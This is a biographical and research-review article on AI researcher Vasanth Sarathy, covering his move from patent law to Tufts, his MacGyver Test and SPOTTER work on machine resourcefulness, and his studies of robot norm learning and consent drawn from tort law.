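# Vasanth Sarathy's career from patent law to cognitive robotics at Tufts

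## Career from engineering and patent law to Tufts

Vasanth Sarathy is an artificial intelligence researcher who came to the field from electrical engineering and patent law. He practised intellectual property law in Boston for nearly ten years. He then earned a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Tufts University, worked for the research firm SIFT, and joined the Tufts computer science faculty as a research assistant professor. Much of his published work concerns machines facing situations their designers did not plan for. He has written about how a robot might improvise when its usual plan fails and how it should learn what people permit and forbid. More recently he has studied how well large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) handle social situations and arguments.

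Sarathy's career is easy to follow up to 2020 but less clear after that. The fullest account is *Drawing on Law to Study AI*, a 2023 profile from his law school, at Boston University, based on an interview with him. It disagrees with other records in a few places.

### Engineering and patent work

Sarathy studied electrical engineering at the University of Arkansas on a full scholarship and received his bachelor's degree in 2003. He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where, according to Boston University, he was pursuing a doctorate. Tufts University lists only a master's degree from MIT, dated 2005, and his entry in the Martindale lawyers' directory, *Vasanth Sarathy*, gives the same degree and year. He probably entered the doctoral programme and left with a master's, as engineering students in the United States often do.

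While at MIT he learned that Ropes & Gray, a Boston law firm, needed engineers who could understand the technology behind its clients' inventions. He registered with the US Patent Office, took its exam and changed careers.

He could do this without a law degree because the US Patent Office does not require one to represent inventors before it. Anyone who does so for a living must register with the office, which normally requires a technical education and passing the office's exam. People who register without being lawyers are called patent agents. They can draft patent applications and argue for them before the office, but they cannot take a patent dispute to court or give general legal advice.

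This work, called patent prosecution, involves drafting patent applications and arguing for them before a patent office. The drafter talks to the inventor, describes how the invention works, and writes the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would stop other people from doing. An examiner then searches earlier patents and publications and commonly rejects some or all of the claims, for example because someone had already made the invention or because the step from earlier work would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The drafter responds by disputing the examiner's reading or narrowing the claims, and this can take several rounds. Someone who does this for years spends a lot of time asking inventors exactly what is new in their ideas.

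Sarathy says he represented Google, Apple and MIT, along with medical device makers and healthcare companies. He also worked with litigators and advised on data security and privacy. Martindale lists him as an associate at the firm with 17 practice areas, including prosecution, patent infringement, telecommunications and medical devices.

He earned a JD from Boston University in 2010 while working full time, a combination he remembers as "absolutely insane", and Massachusetts admitted him to practise the same year. He probably enrolled in 2007 or earlier, since a JD normally takes three years of full-time study. This conflicts with the 2023 profile, which has him enrolling "five years later", apparently five years after he took up patent work. Sarathy puts his time at Ropes & Gray at "nearly a decade", and he left for Tufts in 2015, so he must have started around 2005 or 2006, and five years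 after that would be 2010 or 2011. Perhaps the five years actually run from his MIT degree to his law degree. He seems to have spent about the first half of his time at the firm as a patent agent and the second half as a lawyer.

By then he was on track to become a partner. He said he left because he was curious about his clients. He wanted to study "how the human mind works and how we humans are creative", and in particular how people come up with inventions. He was 35 when he started at Tufts. He gave this explanation to his law school eight years later, and such recollections tend to get neater with time. The order of his first papers only partly supports it.

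### The doctorate at Tufts

Sarathy describes his degree as a "dual-PhD" in computer science and cognitive science. Tufts University lists a single PhD, dated 2020, so it is one doctorate in two fields. Joint degrees of this kind are established there. Tufts University's *Graduate Students* lists one current doctoral student who combines cognitive science with science and engineering education and another who combines it with human development.

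His two advisers were Matthias Scheutz and Daniel Dennett. Scheutz is a computer scientist whose fields include cognitive modelling, natural language understanding and robots that work with people. Dennett, who died in 2024, was a philosopher of mind known partly for the view that people make sense of an agent's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

Scheutz directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. Human-robot interaction, or HRI, is the study and design of how people and robots communicate and act together. The laboratory works in cognitive robotics, building robots that perceive, reason, plan and communicate using models of how minds work. Its main tool is DIARC, a control architecture that joins vision, language, reasoning and action in one system. Sarathy's research page includes an overview of DIARC that Scheutz and several colleagues wrote after more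 than 15 years of development. Researchers can combine DIARC's separate components in different ways for different robots, and they use it both to run experiments with people and to model human thinking. Its most distinctive feature is that a person can explain a new object, action or rule to a robot once, in ordinary language, and the robot can use it from then on.

Such rules include social norms, which are shared expectations about what people should or should not do in a given context, like keeping quiet in a library. Norms are hard to program because they change from place to place and people rarely state them in full, which is part of why the laboratory wanted robots that could learn them.

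Sarathy's page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists papers from 2016 onward. A paper from February of that year is about getting a robot to follow basic norms, and the others from 2016 are about how a machine can work out what objects can be used for. The MacGyver Test, his proposal for measuring resourcefulness in machines, followed in April 2017. He went to Tufts to study invention but published on norms first, presumably because the laboratory was working on them when he arrived.

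By the end of 2020 dblp has him on eleven conference and workshop papers and two journal articles. Scheutz is a co-author of ten of those thirteen. Dennett is a co-author of none, so whatever he contributed to Sarathy's thinking has to be looked for in the ideas. (The bibliography does not cover philosophy well, but Sarathy's own research page shows no paper with Dennett either.)

Evana Gizzi, Scheutz, Sarathy and others built a program that learns from a single example to recognise when something is going wrong in an aircraft cockpit. They tested it in 24 flight simulator trials with people at the controls, and it detected and reasoned about the anomalies in every one. That is encouraging for a proof of concept, but far too few trials to show how the program would perform in a real aircraft.

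The same page includes an abstract of Sarathy's thesis but not its title. In it he argues that statistical machine learning, despite its successes, still lacks abilities that toddlers and even some animals have. He proposes that an artificial agent should reason with a symbolic model of its world and revise that model as things change and evidence comes in. The agent would do this at every level, from interpreting a sentence to choosing an action. It could then notice gaps in its knowledge, look for answers, and explain to people what it did. He singles out creative problem solving as requiring "sense-breaking," the reverse of making sense, in which the agent drops assumptions of its own that block a solution.

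The thesis is ambitious, and the abstract describes a research programme more than it reports results. It does explain how Sarathy came to work on both inventive and well-behaved machines. An agent that can inspect its assumptions can discard a bad one when it is stuck and can also check its plans against a norm.

### SIFT and its government clients

Sarathy's title at SIFT (Smart Information Flow Technologies) was Senior Researcher of AI. He writes that he worked closely with the US Department of Defense and the intelligence community on several AI projects, which he does not name. In 2022 Christopher Geib, Jeffrey Rye and Sarathy published a way for a program to represent space from the point of view of whoever is moving through it, as a set of spaces and the portals between them. Most earlier work had relied on one fixed set of coordinates. They added their method to a system developed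 for ASIST, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Given the date, this was probably SIFT work.

Sarathy does not give dates for his time at SIFT on his own pages. In 2023, when he was already on the Tufts faculty, Boston University described his time at SIFT in the past tense and said it had lasted nearly three years. These details fit best if he joined soon after finishing his doctorate in 2020 and left in about 2023.

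It is hard to reconcile with another statement in the same profile, which places his research on consent between people and robots at SIFT. His paper on the subject, written with Thomas Arnold and Scheutz, first appeared in February 2019 and came out in a journal later that year, when he was still a doctoral student and Scheutz was his adviser. He may have started at SIFT before he graduated, or continued working on consent once he got there, but the profile more probably combined two periods. The consent paper belongs with his doctoral work, and he says he could not have written it without his law school classes in torts, the law of civil wrongs.

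The papers from his SIFT years differ from the earlier ones in that many are about text. From 2021 he published with Scott Friedman, Sonja Schmer-Galunder and others on programs that extract from documents what the writers or speakers believe about cause and effect. For a 2023 paper, the group ran such a program on interviews about the health of mothers and children in Bihar, India. They reported that its output agreed with what experts had found by coding the interviews by hand, and that it also revealed some new patterns. A related project aimed to detect which cultural values a passage supports or contradicts, using 384 values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. He also began his research on arguments and misinformation in this period.

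He never really left the Tufts group, however. Papers on planning and problem solving with Scheutz kept appearing in 2021 and 2022.

### Tufts and Leidos

Sarathy was on the Tufts faculty when the 2023 profile came out, though no source gives the month of his appointment. In April 2024 he gave his post as Research Assistant Professor of Computer Science, and he described himself the same way on a second personal page in September 2025. Research professorships at American universities are usually outside the tenure system and depend largely on grants.

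Two sources from 2026 place Sarathy at Leidos, a large American defence and technology contractor. In February, The Org's *Vasanth Sarathy*, an entry in a directory of companies and their staff, listed him as leading a team there, with Tufts and SIFT as previous roles. The Org is a third party and could easily have got this wrong. Buzzsprout's *Vasanth Sarathy* is better evidence because it is his host biography for *Code & Cure*, a podcast about AI in healthcare, and he presumably wrote or approved it. In June, it described him as a Principal Research Scientist at Leidos. He hosts the podcast with Laura Hagopian, an emergency physician.

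But the podcast's other biography of him, in Code & Cure's *Contributors*, still listed him in May 2026 as a research assistant professor who also had a consulting business. His profile on Tufts University's engineering site gave the same title in June, and the university's cognitive science programme still used it in November, when it named him and Scheutz as joint advisers of a doctoral student.

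The most recent evidence is *Faculty*, the Tufts University computer science department's list, as it stood on 4 December 2026. Sarathy appears there as an "Affiliate", in a group with adjunct professors and visiting scholars. The department does not seem to class research professors as affiliates by default, because it lists another research professor, Susan Landau, among its regular faculty.

Leidos had probably become his main employer by early 2026, with Tufts a looser connection. Outdated biographies would explain why several sites still give his old title, but not how a new title got onto the department's list. The matter is not quite settled, because neither source for Leidos gives a starting date or comes from the company.

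If his host biography on Buzzsprout is right, Sarathy's work at Leidos continues his thesis fairly directly. According to the biography, he works on AI systems that track their own beliefs and assumptions, store them in a memory that people can inspect, and explain their actions. The intended users are human decision-makers in what the biography calls "mission-critical settings".

Law still comes up in Sarathy's work. In *Using AI Can Make You Look More Guilty In Court*, an April 2026 episode of Code & Cure, he and Hagopian discussed an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI system had caught the problem, but no more lenient if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms made them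 less inclined to blame the radiologist.

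## Research on invention and creative problem solving

Sarathy left law because he wanted to know how people invent things. Most of his work on the question concerns a more modest ability, resourcefulness, which means getting a job done with whatever is at hand. He argues that researchers can define resourcefulness formally, test for it in a machine, and build it by combining explicit planning with experiment and learning.

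In this field, a planner is a program with a written list of facts about its surroundings and actions it can take, including each action's required conditions and effects. Given a goal, the program searches for a sequence of actions to reach it. This works well as long as the list is complete, but if a necessary action is missing, the planner finds no plan and stops. Sarathy studies what a machine should do in that situation.

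### The MacGyver Test

In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) proposed giving a machine a problem that it cannot solve with its current knowledge and observing how it responds. The name comes from a 1980s television series whose hero got out of danger with paper clips and rubber bands. In the paper's opening example, someone with a linty suit and no lint remover winds duct tape back onto its roll with the sticky side out, then rolls it over the suit.

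The definition uses the standard vocabulary of planning. A planning domain consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows when an agent takes a given action. Sarathy and Scheutz put one such domain inside another. The larger one, the agent's "world", contains everything that a machine with its particular sensors and motors could perceive or do. The smaller one, its "subdomain", is the part of that world the agent is aware of at the moment. A MacGyver problem is a goal that the agent could reach in its world but cannot reach in its subdomain. (The published formula actually requires every newly reachable state to satisfy the goal. They must mean at least one, since their own examples would fail the stricter condition.)

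One of those examples has a robot arm, a towel at location L1, a block at L2 and an empty location L3. The robot can represent where an object is, which location the arm is near, and whether the arm is touching or holding something. Its five actions are reach, grasp, lift, carry and release. When asked to move the block to L3, it uses each once, in that order.

Now suppose the robot must achieve the same goal without touching the block. To carry the block, the robot must hold it. It can hold the block only by lifting it, which requires touching it, and it touches the block by grasping it. Every plan that moves the block therefore breaks the new rule, so the goal is unreachable in the robot's subdomain.

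The goal is reachable in the robot's world, because the arm could also push things and the towel could cover the block. Sarathy and Scheutz call discovering such missing pieces a domain extension. The robot needs a new relation, "covered", and a new action, "push". Once it has both, it can use ordinary planning to lay the towel over the block and push the two together to L3. The researchers call the combination of actions and domain changes that gets an agent to this point an "insightful strategy", and compare it to the moment when a person suddenly sees how to solve a puzzle.

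The definitions also allow for domain contraction, where the agent removes something from its picture of the world. This would presumably help a robot that is stuck because it falsely believes, for example, that a broken tool works. But the authors set contraction aside for brevity and did not develop it here or in the journal version a year later. The omission is odd, given how much Sarathy's thesis emphasizes dropping one's own assumptions.

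The 2017 paper does not explain how the robot would come up with "covered" and "push". *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) sketches an answer, using a cup instead of a towel. The robot starts with a single pick-and-place action and breaks it into its components. It drops the requirement to hold an object up while moving it sideways, which gives it a "nudge" action. While trying to relax other requirements, it turns the cup over on top of the block and notices that the block has disappeared. It invents a relation between cup and block to account for this, and finds by experiment that the block now moves with the cup. The sketch was not a working program, and Sarathy and Scheutz wrote that nobody had yet achieved a general solution.

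They also proved that deciding whether something is a MacGyver problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A stuck agent therefore has no efficient general way to tell whether it is missing something or the task is impossible, and has to rely on rules of thumb. No algorithm can exactly compute their proposed measure of a problem's difficulty. They left the score for an agent's performance undefined, so their 2017 work offered a method for writing tests more than a finished test.

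They still preferred their test to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. They repeated the common complaint that the judge is easy to fool, and added that the verdict is subjective and all-or-nothing. Conversation also doesn't test whether a machine can handle objects or make do with limited resources. Their model of resourcefulness was the crew of Apollo 13, who lowered the carbon dioxide in their spacecraft with a device made from a sock, a plastic bag, the cover of a flight manual and duct tape. MacGyver problems vary in difficulty, and an examiner can give credit for partial progress.

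This is a good case for testing resourcefulness separately, but the examiner has to know the extent of the agent's existing knowledge. That is easy with a planner, because its designers can print its list of actions. Nobody can print such a list for a large language model, so the examiner cannot be sure that a given problem lies outside the model's knowledge.

### Programs that get themselves unstuck

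Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, turned the idea into a program. They combined a planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. SPOTTER works as follows:

1. The planner looks for a plan, and if it finds one, the agent carries it out.
2. If there is no plan, the agent tries out low-level moves such as stepping forward, turning and picking things up, at first more or less at random. After each move the program checks whether the planner could now reach the goal.
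3. When it can, the program works backwards through the new plan to find the fewest facts that must hold for the plan to succeed. These facts become a subgoal, and a separate learner uses the agent's experience to learn how to bring them about.
4. The program looks for starting conditions from which that learner succeeds reliably. The conditions, the subgoal and the learned behaviour together form a new operator, the planner's term for an action with its conditions and effects, and the planner can use it from then on.

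The test environment was MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional grid worlds. The agent had to solve three puzzles in a row, each with two rooms and a locked door between them. In the first, it had to fetch a key and open the door, which the planner could nearly always manage alone. In the second, a ball blocked the door, and the planner had no operator for moving it. The third had the same ball, but the agent had to reach a square in the far corner of the second room.

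Sarathy and colleagues compared SPOTTER with three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state. Two of the three had the same high-level actions as SPOTTER. They averaged the results of ten runs, each with 10,000 attempts at the first puzzle, 20,000 at the second and 10,000 at the third. Over those attempts, SPOTTER learned faster and earned more reward than all three. It did no new learning on the third puzzle because its planner reused the operator from the second. The Q-learners needed about 800,000 to 1,000,000 attempts to settle on a solution, but they eventually did better than SPOTTER.

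Sarathy and colleagues do not consider that last point a serious flaw, because SPOTTER gains knowledge it can reuse. Their argument is fair for a new goal in the same rooms, but it applies to little else, since they say the operator would fail if the door moved by a single cell.

The operator is also harder to read than "move the ball out of the way" suggests. The example the paper prints in full has more than a hundred preconditions, mostly about which numbered objects the agent is facing and which are in the same room as the agent. The researchers found that operators needed fewer conditions if the program explored for longer. The designers had already supplied the concept of a "blocked" door. SPOTTER invented an action but no new concept, so it covers only part of what the cup example requires.

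Other researchers have worked on the same problem with more realistic objects. Nair and Chernova (2020), in *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction*, cite the MacGyver definition and study robots that build a replacement for a missing tool. Their planner scores combinations of objects by shape, material and whether the parts can be attached. On six kinds of tool, including hammers, ladles and squeegees, it cut the search effort by about 93% compared with standard methods. This is decent evidence that explicit knowledge about objects helps a machine improvise, at least when researchers have worked out beforehand which properties matter.

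In *BIPLEX* (2022), Sarathy and Scheutz argued that search alone is not enough, because a stuck agent may need facts that it can get only by trying things. They tested their program, which describes objects by their properties, in a simulated kitchen. The program had no egg yolk, which it represented as yellow, liquid and fatty, so it listed 79 combinations of ingredients that might have those properties. Yogurt with oil produced nothing, but the second try, yogurt with applesauce, produced a mixture with the right properties. This result was only simulated, and Sarathy and Scheutz had written the simulation's outcomes in advance. The work was a position paper and left comparison with other planners to future work.

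Sarathy has also studied how people get unstuck. In *Using Puzzle Video Games to Study Cognitive Processes in Human Insight*, Sarathy, Rabb and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people 13 puzzles in which some of the walls were fake. Nearly everyone solved the first nine, but only 24% solved the twelfth. One woman discovered early on that she could walk through walls and finished the tenth puzzle in 4.9 seconds. Another woman had never tried it and ran out of time on that puzzle after five minutes. On the next puzzle, the second woman took 37 seconds and the first took 169, apparently because her shortcut had let her skip discoveries that she now needed. Two people cannot establish much, but the pattern is a useful warning to anyone building problem-solving programs that an insight that solves one problem can leave an agent less prepared for the next.

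### Inventiveness without the structure

The rival view is that none of this machinery is necessary, because a general model that learns from enough text will pick up what objects are good for and how people improvise with them, without anyone writing down states or operators. This approach avoids the weakest point of SPOTTER and BIPLEX, which is that people have to choose the relevant facts and properties before the machine can use them creatively.

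*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on this kind of problem. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to draft everyday problems and make them progressively harder, and people checked the results. Of the 1,683 problems, 377 had no solution, and 1,073 required using an object in an unconventional way, such as rolling dough with a wine bottle. The models answered in words and handled no objects.

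On the solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an efficient solution 18.9% of the time and an unworkable one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, 37.5% of the time. On a sample of 323 problems, most models got 35% to 42% right, while a randomly chosen person's answer was right 65.1% of the time. With several attempts at each problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a workable solution, but it rarely identified the problems that had none.

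Tian and colleagues improved the models' answers by having them check whether each step was feasible, or list possible uses for every object before settling on a plan. Both methods are a little like what Sarathy builds into his programs, but adding them took only a sentence or two of instruction. The scores are three years old and come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are very weak evidence of what language models can do now.

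Sarathy has expressed doubt that current AI systems can think creatively. In the 2024 puzzle study, he and his colleagues wrote that language models cannot free themselves from the biases in their training data, and so cannot restructure a problem as people and some animals do. They did not test any language models on the puzzles. In his 2023 interview with Boston University, Sarathy said that AI systems could reproduce existing kinds of cartoon captions but were "not original enough yet" and could not come up with "completely different ways of thinking or new ideas".

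On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that he found it "working with Claude". He released the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

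No model could have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had found one in 167 years. An earlier sign came in August, when Anthropic described a failed attempt on the hypothesis in which Claude made unexpected progress on a related question. Claude raised the proven minimum share of the relevant cases in which the hypothesis holds from 41.6% to 67.2%. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), said this showed that AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research" and not just of solving problems people give it. As a general statement about AI, Sarathy's remark about new ideas is out of date.

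One can still ask how much new thinking a new proof offers. Alpöge said his was more than 250,000 pages long. When AI disproved another famous conjecture in July, an expert quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* compared the result to a stone tablet announcing that cancer can be cured. People want to learn something from the answer. That worry is reasonable, but it hardly counts against the originality of whoever or whatever finds such proofs.

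The proof does less to undermine the theory of MacGyver problems. Under the main definition, the Riemann hypothesis was never a MacGyver problem, because the rules of proof were already known and the difficulty was finding the right steps. Sarathy and Scheutz also mentioned an alternative definition, in which an insight is whatever makes it possible to find a solution in a reasonable time. That fits mathematics much better, since a good new concept can greatly shorten a search. By that definition, a general model has now done what Sarathy thought would need explicit structure, though the proof was still checked in a formal language.

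A model that proves theorems may well be good at physical improvisation too, but its proofs are not evidence of that. A computer can check a proof quickly and as often as necessary, but a robot that grips a coin in pliers to turn a screw has to try it to find out whether the coin slips, and a failed attempt may strip the screw.

It is also not evidence about humour, which Sarathy was discussing when he made the remark. He draws cartoons and had been making slow progress on an AI tool to suggest ideas for them. "It doesn't understand why something is funny," he told Boston University. He says a single-panel cartoon sets up a familiar scene and then breaks the reader's expectation, and the joke fails if the break comes before the reader has formed that expectation or too long after. A cartoonist therefore has to predict what a stranger is thinking, and no program like Lean can verify that the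 joke worked.

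## Norms and consent in robots

A robot that can improvise can also do things that people find rude or frightening. Sarathy argues that robots working among people therefore need explicit social norms, each tied to the contexts where it applies, so that they can check their plans against those norms before acting. He also thinks robots will sometimes have to break a norm, and that the legal doctrine of consent is a good guide to when they may.

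### A knife in the kitchen

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes how DIARC, the architecture of Scheutz's laboratory, could take norms into account. In its example, someone at home asks a robot, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" DIARC turns the request into a goal and splits it into three steps: find an object, pick it up and bring it to the person.

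The robot uses affordance rules to find the object. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for an agent in a context, such as cutting with a knife. An affordance rule specifies which action an object affords, given a feature of the object and the kind of context. The rule in the example is that if an object has a sharp edge and the robot is working in a kitchen, the robot can cut with it.

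Each rule carries an interval that shows how far to trust it, here [0.8, 1]. The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty in a way that distinguishes missing evidence from contrary evidence. The lower number is the amount of evidence for a claim, and the upper number is one minus the amount of evidence against it. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that there is no evidence either way or that the evidence is evenly balanced. With intervals, a claim with no evidence gets [0, 1], while a claim with evenly balanced evidence gets a narrow interval around 0.5.

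Suppose the robot's vision system is 0.95 confident that a knife has a sharp edge, and the robot is fully certain that it is in a kitchen. It multiplies these two numbers by its confidence in the rule:

0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76

Nothing counts against the conclusion that "the robot can cut with this knife", so the upper number stays at 1 and the interval is [0.76, 1]. The remaining 0.24 is uncommitted.

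Rules of the same form cover manners. The robot should normally hold a knife by the blade and offer the handle, but it may take the handle if the blade is dirty. In the example the blade is dirty, so the robot picks up the knife by the handle and has to carry it to someone.

Before each action, the robot uses the Structure Mapping Engine to compare its plan with situations in its memory. This program scores how well the relationships in one situation match those in another, even if the objects differ. The robot has no memory of approaching a person with a knife in a kitchen, so it compares the plan with three other scenes. The closest match, with a score of 0.4465, is someone coming up behind a person and hitting them with a baseball bat. Surprising someone with flowers scores 0.4285, and carrying a hot saucepan behind people while warning them scores 0.2910. Because the closest match is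 an attack, the robot changes its plan and adds a warning before it approaches. The saucepan scene then becomes the best match, and since nobody did anything wrong in it, the robot goes ahead.

This design is appealing because people can inspect it. If the robot keeps shouting warnings for no good reason, its designers can find the remembered scene responsible and correct it.

But the check uses only the best match, and the bat scored just 0.018 higher than the flowers, on what Sarathy and colleagues say is no particular scale. With a slightly different description of the scene, the flowers could have come first, and the robot would have walked up silently with the knife. It would be safer to change the plan whenever any close match is an attack. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no trial with people. Sarathy and colleagues had only started to build the affordance rules into DIARC,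 and they listed memory management and the amount of computing required among the problems left to solve.

### Learning norms from people

Sarathy and Scheutz also worked with Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, on where a robot could get its norms. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 100 people looked at photographs of everyday scenes and typed what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. Another 360 people then judged lists of actions for the same scenes. The norms depended heavily on context. The researchers compared 56 actions, the seven that people most often called permitted in each of eight scenes, and only five came up in more than one scene.

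Their learning program starts with no evidence about a norm, so its interval is [0, 1]. Each person's yes or no answer shifts the interval a little, and as answers accumulate, the interval narrows around the share of people who said yes.

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, also from 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tried the program on two simulated agents that move from a library into a boardroom. In the survey, 42% of people had said that talking was permitted in the library. The first agent always knew which room it was in and arrived at the interval [0.27, 0.64], which contains 0.42. The second was unsure of its location near the doorway, so it counted some observations towards both rooms. It arrived at [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but doesn't contain 0.42. The researchers had expected the narrowing, because the second agent used more data for each room.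 Still, the second agent should have ended up less certain than the first, because its information was worse.

Both agents learned from survey answers, which is easier than learning from what people do. A robot that treats all behaviour as evidence of what is permitted could see a child running in a library and conclude that running is allowed there. The program can give some sources less weight than others, but in these tests it weighted all sources equally.

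A follow-up, *Cognitive properties of norm representations* (2021), again found that norms were specific to their contexts, and that this was more true of norms about what people should do than of norms about what they should not. If that holds generally, a robot could apply its prohibitions in a new setting more safely than its other norms.

### Consent as a reason to break a norm

People generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front, but someone about to be hit by a car would hardly object to a robot pushing them clear from behind. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue that consent explains such exceptions, and that researchers on human-robot interaction should study it in its own right.

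They take their categories from the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs such as battery and trespass for which the wrongdoer owes the victim damages. Tort law applies between strangers, and consent can make lawful what would otherwise be battery, such as a punch in a boxing match. Contract law was unsuitable because it covers people who have negotiated an agreement, and most everyday encounters involve none. Criminal law was unsuitable because it brings in guilty states of mind and punishment. Sarathy drew on his law school classes for this part of the work.

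The paper distinguishes five kinds of consent:

- Actual consent is a person's real willingness to let something happen. The person may put it into words, or others may infer it from what the person does. When a maître d' steps close and asks "May I?", a guest who holds out his arms has consented to the removal of his coat, although neither of them mentioned it.
- Apparent consent exists when someone has not agreed but the other person reasonably believes that they have. At the end of a successful business meeting, a man shakes the hand of someone who, unknown to him, objects to touching.
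- Presumed consent applies when the actor knows that the other person has not agreed but reasonably believes they would if asked. A bystander pushes a child out of the path of traffic and breaks the child's arm. The law asks for a further justification in such cases, for example that the contact was minor and customary.
- Constructive consent holds even against the person's objections. A police officer at the scene of an accident makes a driver wait in his car, although the driver demands to leave. The law treats the driver as consenting because a reasonable person would.
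- Reluctant consent is agreement without enthusiasm. A taxi driver takes a route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and the passenger says nothing. The driver may have a legal defence, but he should notice if the passenger looks away from the window, and consider another route.

The paper's main example is a robot waiter that has to decide when to take a customer's plate. A customer can say "You may take my plate", but most say nothing, and the waiter infers actual consent from how they arrange their knife and fork, push the plate away or lean back as it approaches. If a customer has put the cutlery in the "finished" position by accident, the consent is only apparent, and a robot that ignores the customer's hand reaching for the fork will take the plate from someone who is still eating. When a customer has not thought about the plate but would not mind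 losing it, the case is closer to presumed consent, and the waiter may not learn that the guess was right until the customer smiles after it picks up the plate.

A consent cue is a word, gesture or arrangement of objects that shows others whether they have permission. Sarathy and colleagues sort cues by whether they grant permission, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it or make it conditional. A customer who holds a palm over the wine glass and says "not yet" is withholding permission for now, so the waiter should come back later. A customer who will accept only a 1991 Argentinian Malbec has made permission conditional. Objects can also be cues, so a waiter may clear an almost empty mug after the customer leaves the bar, but not if the customer's bag is still on the seat.

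The robot also has to work out what a cue refers to and whether it needs consent. A hospital cleaner can throw out a patient's empty food containers without asking, but not the greeting cards next to them. Even asking about the cards could offend the patient by suggesting that the cleaner sees them as rubbish. A robot therefore can't avoid the problem by asking permission for everything.

The paper places heavy demands on a robot's architecture. Even automatic behaviour, such as where the robot looks or how it avoids obstacles, has to stop or change when consent is withdrawn or changes. The robot needs general knowledge about property and the duties of different roles, so that it can tell when a cleaner's job outweighs a patient's ownership of a food container. It has to combine speech with what it sees and keep track of objects as they move. It must judge whether a person is able to consent,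 since a child or someone who is drunk may not be. In an emergency, it has to settle conflicts between norms almost immediately.

Sarathy and colleagues suggested explicit rules to connect cues with actions. They doubted that statistical language processing would be enough if it could not represent how context changes the force of an utterance. They wrote this before today's large language models existed. In 2026, Sarathy helped test how well these models handle norms.

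They also cite the 2017 work on norms as groundwork, and the two would fit together well. A wide interval for "this customer has finished" would mean that the robot should ask, and a narrow one near zero would mean that it should leave the plate alone. The paper offers a framework and a long list of research questions, but it does not develop this connection or describe a working robot.

### Tort law and table manners

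Courts mostly apply tort law after the fact, to decide whether someone is liable, whereas a robot has to decide before it acts. This makes the first two categories less useful than they look. Actual consent is a state of mind, which a robot cannot observe. When it reaches for the plate, it can have only a reasonable belief that the customer agrees, and it has that in cases of apparent consent too. The distinction helps determine whether the robot should apologise afterwards, but not what it should do. The law also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a robot's belief counts as reasonable, so the designers would have to decide that.

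The other categories do better. When consent is presumed, the robot knows that nobody has agreed, so it can apply a stricter standard. It might also detect reluctance in a person's face or posture. But reluctance generally makes no difference in law, as Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge, so one of their most useful categories for everyday manners owes little to legal doctrine.

The categories may also not suit every society, since they come from the common law and the three court cases that the paper cites are all from Massachusetts. The authors reply that legal principles "merely serve as a guide" to social situations that are otherwise hard to analyze. In a paragraph that was not in their preprint five months earlier, they add that what counts as presumed consent in one culture may not in another. This is a fair answer, but it means that consent depends largely on local custom, which a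 robot would have to learn from the people around it with something like the 2017 program.

The authors argue that consent covers more than user preferences, which engineers already know how to measure. They say they can hold this view without giving robots any legal status as persons. They believe people expect robots to behave more like persons than like washing machines. Their better argument concerns people who never chose to use the robot. A robot vacuum cleaner may record video of a guest, and its owner's settings don't show whether the guest agreed. Consent has to come from whoever the action affects, so the user's preferences are not enough.

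### Experiments with robots that touch and serve

Sarathy and colleagues proposed repeating well-known experiments on human-robot interaction with consent as one of the variables. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

The paper cites an earlier study, *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), in which a robot wiped the forearms of 56 people. The robot told some people that it was cleaning the arm and others that it was comforting them, either before or after the touch. The movement was always the same, but people responded better when they believed it was for cleaning. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) found the same preference for practical touch in an online study of 163 people. These results support the idea that people give permission for a purpose and not just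 for a movement.

Chen and colleagues also found that people responded less favourably when the robot spoke before touching them, which casts some doubt on the 2016 kitchen robot's remedy of giving a warning. The voice may have startled them, and the arm took about seven seconds to arrive, which may have been warning enough. Someone with their back to a robot holding a knife would not see its arm move, so the kitchen robot should probably still speak. But designers cannot assume that a spoken warning always helps. A warning also isn't a request for consent, because the robot announces what it will do without asking.

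People can like a touch they never agreed to. PsyPost's *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (2021) describes an experiment by Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer in which a robot patted some of 48 students on the hand during a conversation. The pat made those students feel better and made them more compliant. This would count as a success in a survey of preferences, but consent depends on whether the students had agreed to that kind of influence.

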